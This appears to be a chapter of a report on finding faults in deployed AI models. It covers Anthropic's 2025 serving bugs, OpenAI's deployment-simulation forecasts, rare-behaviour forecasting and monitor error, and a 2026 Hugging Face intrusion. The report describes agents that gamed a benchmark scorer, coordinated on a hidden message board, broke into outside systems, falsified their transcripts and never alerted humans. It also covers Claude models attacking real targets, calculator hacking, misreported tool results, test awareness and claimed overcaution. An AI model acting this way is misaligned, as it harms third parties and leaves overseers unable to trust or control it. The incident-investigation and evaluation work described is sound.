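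From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. From 25 August, a configuration error on Google's chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that should rarely appear. The answer to a question in English might contain Thai characters.

The remaining fault affected how the system chose each token. The system used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug. In late August engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

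| Fault | Models affected | Share of requests | Onset | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | 5 August, worse from 29 August | Fix deployed 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 August | Change reversed 2 September |
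| Wrong candidates for the next token | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 or 26 August | Reversed 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints grew more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first described two of the faults on 9 September. By then, engineers had deployed fixes for both. The first fix for the routing error came 30 days after the error began. Anthropic has not published the date it identified each cause, so the exact detection lag is unknown.

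The effects were very uneven. The routing error affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon and less than 0.0004 per cent of requests through Google. But about 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

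Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, it still passes a test that grades only the finished program. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic among servers sent far more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers had no clear way to connect them with recent changes and did not find the cause. The compiler bug was also hard to reproduce, because it came and went depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on.

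GPT-4o would have passed its April tests again the next day, because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI needed to add a test that did. Anthropic already had evaluations that measured the quality of answers, but it needed to make them more sensitive and run them on the live systems, which were misrouting requests.

### Diagnosis without reading the conversations

Anthropic's internal controls limit when and how its engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. During the investigation, engineers could see public complaints but could not examine many of the exchanges behind them. A complaint that Claude has become "worse" does little to help engineers find an intermittent fault, because they usually need the exact prompt and answer, and preferably several examples to compare.

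These controls protect people who discuss their health or their employer's code with a chatbot, so removing them would do real harm. Users can waive the protection for one conversation by reporting it. Anthropic asks them to do so, and such reports helped it isolate the 2025 faults. Reports can lead engineers to a cause, but measuring how common a fault is requires a sample of recorded traffic, because the people who report conversations are not a random sample of users.

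Technical records can also help locate the cause of a fault without revealing what anyone wrote. According to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, OpenAI linked feedback to the hardware and group of servers involved when it investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in autumn 2025. Similar records might have exposed Anthropic's routing error early by showing which servers had handled the bad answers. They would not have helped with sycophancy, which shows only in the content of a conversation.

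### What checks on live systems can detect

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. Whether such a check works depends on how many requests a fault affects and how much the score varies without one. Suppose that healthy servers answer 80 per cent of test questions correctly and the wrong servers answer 40 per cent. If the wrong servers handle 0.8 per cent of requests, the average score falls from 80 to 79.68 per cent. To compare one day with another, an engineer needs enough questions for the fall to stand out from chance. For a fall of two standard errors, the number of questions on each day is

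n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the scores before and after. That gives about 126,000 questions a day for the fault as it began, but only about 350 for the fault at its worst, when it affected 16 per cent of requests. Even then, a check that raises an alarm at two standard errors would miss the fall about half the time. A lower threshold would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, which accumulate when the check runs every day.

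Detecting a signal that almost never appears in a healthy system takes far fewer questions. If a fault put Thai characters into one in every 1,000 answers to English questions, 3,000 answers would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Failed requests are even easier to detect, because the software reports them. On 16 June 2026, about 10 per cent of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows a public notice at 17:29. The 2025 routing error affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests, but those requests still produced answers, though poorer ones, and six days passed between the change that made the error worse and the first fix.

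A live check also detects only the faults that its test questions trigger. Short, separate questions sent straight to the model will not reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations, or a fault in the app people use to reach the model.

### Later cases

Most later cases up to November 2026 resemble one of these two episodes. The closest repeat came in March and April 2026, again at Anthropic. Three changes to Claude Code caused symptoms that, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), differed wildly depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first.

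One of the changes, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use inside the company. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days and said more of its staff would use the exact version customers have.

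In another change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. In the third change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, knowingly accepting slightly worse test results. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

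This happened about six months after Anthropic promised continuous checks on its live systems. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the underlying service was unaffected, which narrowed the search. But the faults were in the product built around the model, so checks on that service could not find them. An outside evaluator testing Claude through the API would also have found nothing wrong.

Later OpenAI models had a similar but milder problem than GPT-4o, in that they kept mentioning goblins. A reward signal meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about such creatures, and the habit spread through training data to models in general use. The word is easy to count in live traffic. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of traffic but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, making them about 78 times as common there as elsewhere,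 which pointed clearly to a source. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex.

Complaints do not always lead to one large fault. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, wrote that OpenAI's Codex team had found shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults, but no single problem that would explain a steady decline. Testing can also reveal a problem before users report it. In July 2026 users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data without permission. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* pointed out that OpenAI had already described a comparable case in the model's system card, its published account of testing. The user reports added evidence about the circumstances. OpenAI's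 investigation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), found that the deletions most commonly happened when people ran Codex with full access and no protective barrier, and the model mistook their home folder for a temporary one.

In June 2026 the cause was a policy that Anthropic had hidden. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it applied safeguards to some requests about AI research without making this visible to users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company withdrew the hidden limits after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". In its apology, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly with few false positives, and called this "the wrong tradeoff". Less than two months earlier, it had written that it never intentionally degrades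 its models.

That history made it harder to dismiss the claim, made by several users in late November 2026, that Claude was deliberately spoiling their machine-learning work. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of them compared a model Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for only 4,000. Such a comparison cannot distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes. An Anthropic employee denied that Claude had been trained for sabotage and blamed overcaution, a tendency to apply self-imposed rules too strictly in long sessions, which the company had also seen internally.

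Some users cited Claude's own admissions of error, but Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* quotes the company founder Drew Breunig warning that models readily admit mistakes when pressed, even when their decisions were sound. Sycophancy can therefore make users' complaints unreliable, as well as the model's answers. Users could show that their results were poor, but only Anthropic's records of which safeguards were active in those sessions could rule out another hidden limit.

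## Recorded conversations as a test of behaviour in use

Developers can use stored conversations to test a new model before release, as well as to look into complaints afterwards. OpenAI takes conversations with its current model, has the next model answer the same messages, and counts the bad answers. Its researchers called this technique production evaluations when they described it in December 2025, and now call it deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on data from four GPT-5 models. Because the test messages come from real use, their mix should be close to the new model's operating profile.

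### Replaying conversations with a new model

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next answer, in conditions as close to the live product as they can make them. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list. For each kind on the list, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) labels every answer, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

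For privacy, they used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals. They also left out temporary chats, staff, corporate accounts, Codex, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use and are weak evidence of how the model behaves in products that other companies build on it.

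The data covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

### How accurate the forecasts were

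OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied. These are six of the 20 categories, in flagged answers per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
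|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

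The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. But the simulation underestimated the rate of the browser trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional dependence suggested a slight fall, but the rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives, including a set of "challenging prompts" that OpenAI already used, which were real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Thirteen of the forbidden-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so for 7.

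The other alternative was to assume that rates would not change. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, but this is of limited use because nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers filed only the first set before the release. Those forecasts, filed on 6 March 2026, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts, but the team later found an error that had made those prompts look worse than they were. With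 the error corrected, chance alone would produce an advantage as large as the simulation's about one time in 21. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

To find where the errors came from, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was separate software for generating the answers, and they have since fixed this.

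This is encouraging evidence that recent conversations can stand in for future ones, at least between similar models released within about seven months of each other. Rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. OpenAI included a caution about drifting traffic with its later forecasts for GPT-5.5. A larger change, such as a new tool, would be harder to handle. Conversations recorded before the tool existed contain no requests to use it, so collecting more of them does not help.

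### Looking for faults that nobody listed

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period they studied, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit found the behaviour in a simulation of that release, but they ran it after the release. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in any of their forecasts, so the result shows little about how well the audit would find something rare.

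The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated how common an undetected kind could still be. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of missing any of them, or 0.5 per cent each. They assumed that the audit notices any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A kind expected to occur about 20 times has a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the limit is 20 in 700,000, or one conversation in 35,000.

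The limit depends heavily on the assumption about the audit. If the audit recognised only one occurrence in ten, and still needed ten recognised cases to identify a new behaviour, the limit would be one in 3,500.

Users' reactions can also reveal unlisted faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to delete only some cells. The mistake became apparent when the user ran the macro and lost the data.

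Simulating a single answer cannot provide this kind of evidence, because the recorded user was reacting to the old model and nobody has yet reacted to the new one. Faults that users notice, such as those in the 2025 episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic, may therefore still be discovered only after release. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

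### Whether the model can tell

Recorded conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model they saw suggest, unprompted, that it might be in a test, in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Such remarks have since become much more common, and OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, voiced this awareness much more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its own tests much less informative.

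Williams and colleagues measured the problem in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They first gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conventional tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

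The other two measures used the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from alignment tests. It reasoned about oversight more generally, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 per cent of alignment-test samples. On all three measures, the figure for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the figure for real ones.

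These results support using recorded conversations to test for ordinary misbehaviour. But dangerous situations, such as a chance to disable a monitor, are rare in chat records, so evaluators still have to invent them, and a capable model may notice that they are invented.

### Replaying the work of agents

Long agent tasks are much harder to replay than chats. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, reading and changing files. If the new model takes a different first step, the recorded results of the later steps no longer apply. Running the new model on live systems would avoid this problem but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

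Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses instead. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, they used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff that GPT-5.4 had originally carried out. The simulating model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and asked which was real. Without the additional material, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar when they replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4. A new model is a harder case, because it may take steps that the old record is little help in simulating. The sample also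 included only tasks for which the researchers had the complete code, and employees of an AI company may use agents differently from its customers.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. The GPT-5.6 system card contains forecasts from both ChatGPT and internal traffic, and OpenAI separately reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in programming tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

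### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to publication in return for free use of older OpenAI models. The researchers had newer models answer about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates of misalignment in real ChatGPT use.

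Forecasts made with WildChat were less accurate than those made with recent private data, but still useful. Williams and colleagues found that, for three GPT-5 models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only slightly worse on average.

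WildChat is a poor guide to agents' work. Six categories of behaviour, including falsely claiming to have finished a task, are closely tied to that work. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were only a single greeting.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

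A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, offer a way to estimate such risks from a small sample.

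The method relies on the partly random way a model chooses its words. A model may refuse a dangerous question thousands of times and then answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular question produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. An evaluator who asks each of 1,000 questions once may see only refusals, although some questions have a much higher elicitation probability than others. The evaluator can estimate these probabilities by asking each question many times. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the evaluator can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

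The next step uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, for a score calculated from each elicitation probability p:

score = −log(−log p)

Under this assumption, the highest scores rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of questions grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. The straight line then means that

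−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger numbers.

Suppose the best question in 100 succeeds once in 10^6 attempts, and the best in 1,000 once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will fall by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The best question in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. Small errors in the first measurements can change the forecast considerably. If the second exponent had been 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for the best question in 100,000 would be about once in 340 attempts.

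For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, against 34 per cent for Jones and colleagues' Gumbel method. The Gumbel method's error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 questions to 1.3 with 1,000.

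A deployment can be risky even if no single question is. The chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an outcome has a 1 in 50,000 chance of occurring on each of 100,000 questions, the chance that it occurs at least once is 86 per cent. Jones and colleagues used samples of 1,000 questions to forecast this risk for up to 500,000 questions, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

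Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence. This takes little computation but underestimates how often a model helps, because the model could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected many answers to each question and checked them for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective question would succeed more than half the time.

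All this assumes that the sample and the later questions come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ, which matters because real attackers change their questions once they learn what works. The researchers also did not test the method at the scale of a popular product, which may handle billions of questions. The evaluator has to name the behaviour in advance, and so can use the method to predict how often a known danger will appear but not to discover a new one.

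### Correcting a count for the monitor's errors

OpenAI's graders and Sheahan's judges make mistakes, as does any monitor that reviews live traffic. Recall accounts only for the bad cases that a monitor misses. Its false alarms depend on its specificity, the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged rate combines real cases that the monitor caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

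flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This works for any monitor that flags bad cases more often than harmless ones.

Suppose one interaction in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has 80 per cent recall and 99.9 per cent specificity. In a million interactions, it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The raw count of 1,080 is almost eleven times the true number. The correction formula gives the right answer only if the specificity is known very precisely. If the evaluator believed it was 99.91 per cent, the estimate would be more than double the true number, and if they believed it was 99.89 per cent, the estimate would be negative. For rare behaviour, having people check the flagged cases is usually better than relying on the correction.

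When people have removed the false alarms, or there were no flags at all, only recall matters. With no flags in n interactions, the zero-failure bound of about 3/n applies to the true rate multiplied by recall, because a clean record means only that the monitor flagged nothing. Dividing by recall gives

true rate ≤ 3 / (recall × n)

With 10 million interactions and no flags, the limit is 3 in 10 million if the monitor's recall is perfect. If recall is 10 per cent, the limit is 3 in a million, the same as a perfect monitor would give after a million interactions.

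Forecasts can be accurate even when the graders' recall is low. OpenAI applies the same graders before and after release, so a grader that misses nine in ten cases will do so both times, and the two rates can still agree. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their figures as the output of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect.

To measure recall, an evaluator needs cases whose correct label is known. Sheahan built a test set from real conversations and deliberate attacks, with more misbehaviour than normal traffic contains, and compared the judges' ratings with those of human experts. More capable judges found more of the problems. An evaluator can also plant faults. If a monitor finds all 30 planted faults, its recall for faults of that kind is at least 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But a fault that nobody thought to plant may look different, and the monitor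 could miss it every time. People can look for such faults by reading a random sample of unflagged interactions, but they would have to read about 300,000 interactions to have a 95 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000.

Recall can also change from one model to the next. Some of OpenAI's graders rely on a model's written reasoning, for example to establish whether it knew that a statement was false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If this had halved the graders' recall in the Codex simulation, Astra would have received half as many flags even if it behaved no better.

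## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the log searches that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI did not connect the agents with the break-in until 20 July. The benchmark score could not have revealed the break-in, because it measures only how many tasks a model solved.

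### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the first signs to the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server meant only to supply software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the same server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

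Late on 4 July the server failed under the agents' traffic. Responders then discovered that agents had held administrator control of it since 26 June. They rebuilt the server, fixed the weaknesses they had found and let cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

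As described earlier, a monitor's chance of preventing harm depends on detection, timely intervention and containment. In this case, OpenAI's staff or tools detected something three times within six weeks, so a rule about who must be told of such findings and who can stop a run would have helped more than a monitor with better recall.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

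On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security monitor raised another alert, this time about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of further machines. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

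OpenAI discovered the intrusion when it did largely by chance. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

### Six days on site instead of two

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators could do over three visits.

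The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and later about 200 more. Its staff had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also received the contents of the message board and interviewed roughly eight researchers. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know what the selection had left out.

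On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

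This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and 6 more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with other agents having produced up to 4.7 per cent of the messages. Even so, few incident investigations can estimate what share of the evidence they saw.

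The later visits also changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the investigation had ended after two days, it would have relied on less than a third of the evidence, selected by the company under investigation.

### What the agents did and why

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

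Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. METR found one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

METR believes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The first public accounts had described an attempt to steal answers, and in July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets in order to pass the benchmark. But the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers well before the attack, within four hours according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint work. They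 expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and to reject any obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI had not set up such a check.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the aim as finding solutions. The disagreement matters in practice because locking answer keys away would help against theft but do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer.

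Some of OpenAI's figures fit METR's explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and many of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An impossible task has no genuine solution to steal, so an agent that had worked this out could pass only by deceiving the scorer.

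### What the investigators could not check

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed in May and June and how they responded, and those facts matter a great deal for judging the company's monitoring. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

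The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. They had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its substantive findings.

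Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the team had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR did not notice them lying, but is not confident that it would have.

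The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and METR could have missed more careful falsification. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records.

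### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all such evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three other organisations.

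The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered that it might be on the real internet but dismissed the possibility. In the remaining run, an internal test model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

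Anthropic at first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It saw the newest model's stopping as a possible sign of progress, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. A separate case soon made the misconfigured environment seem a less complete explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. SecurityWeek reports that by September the company was most concerned about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5.

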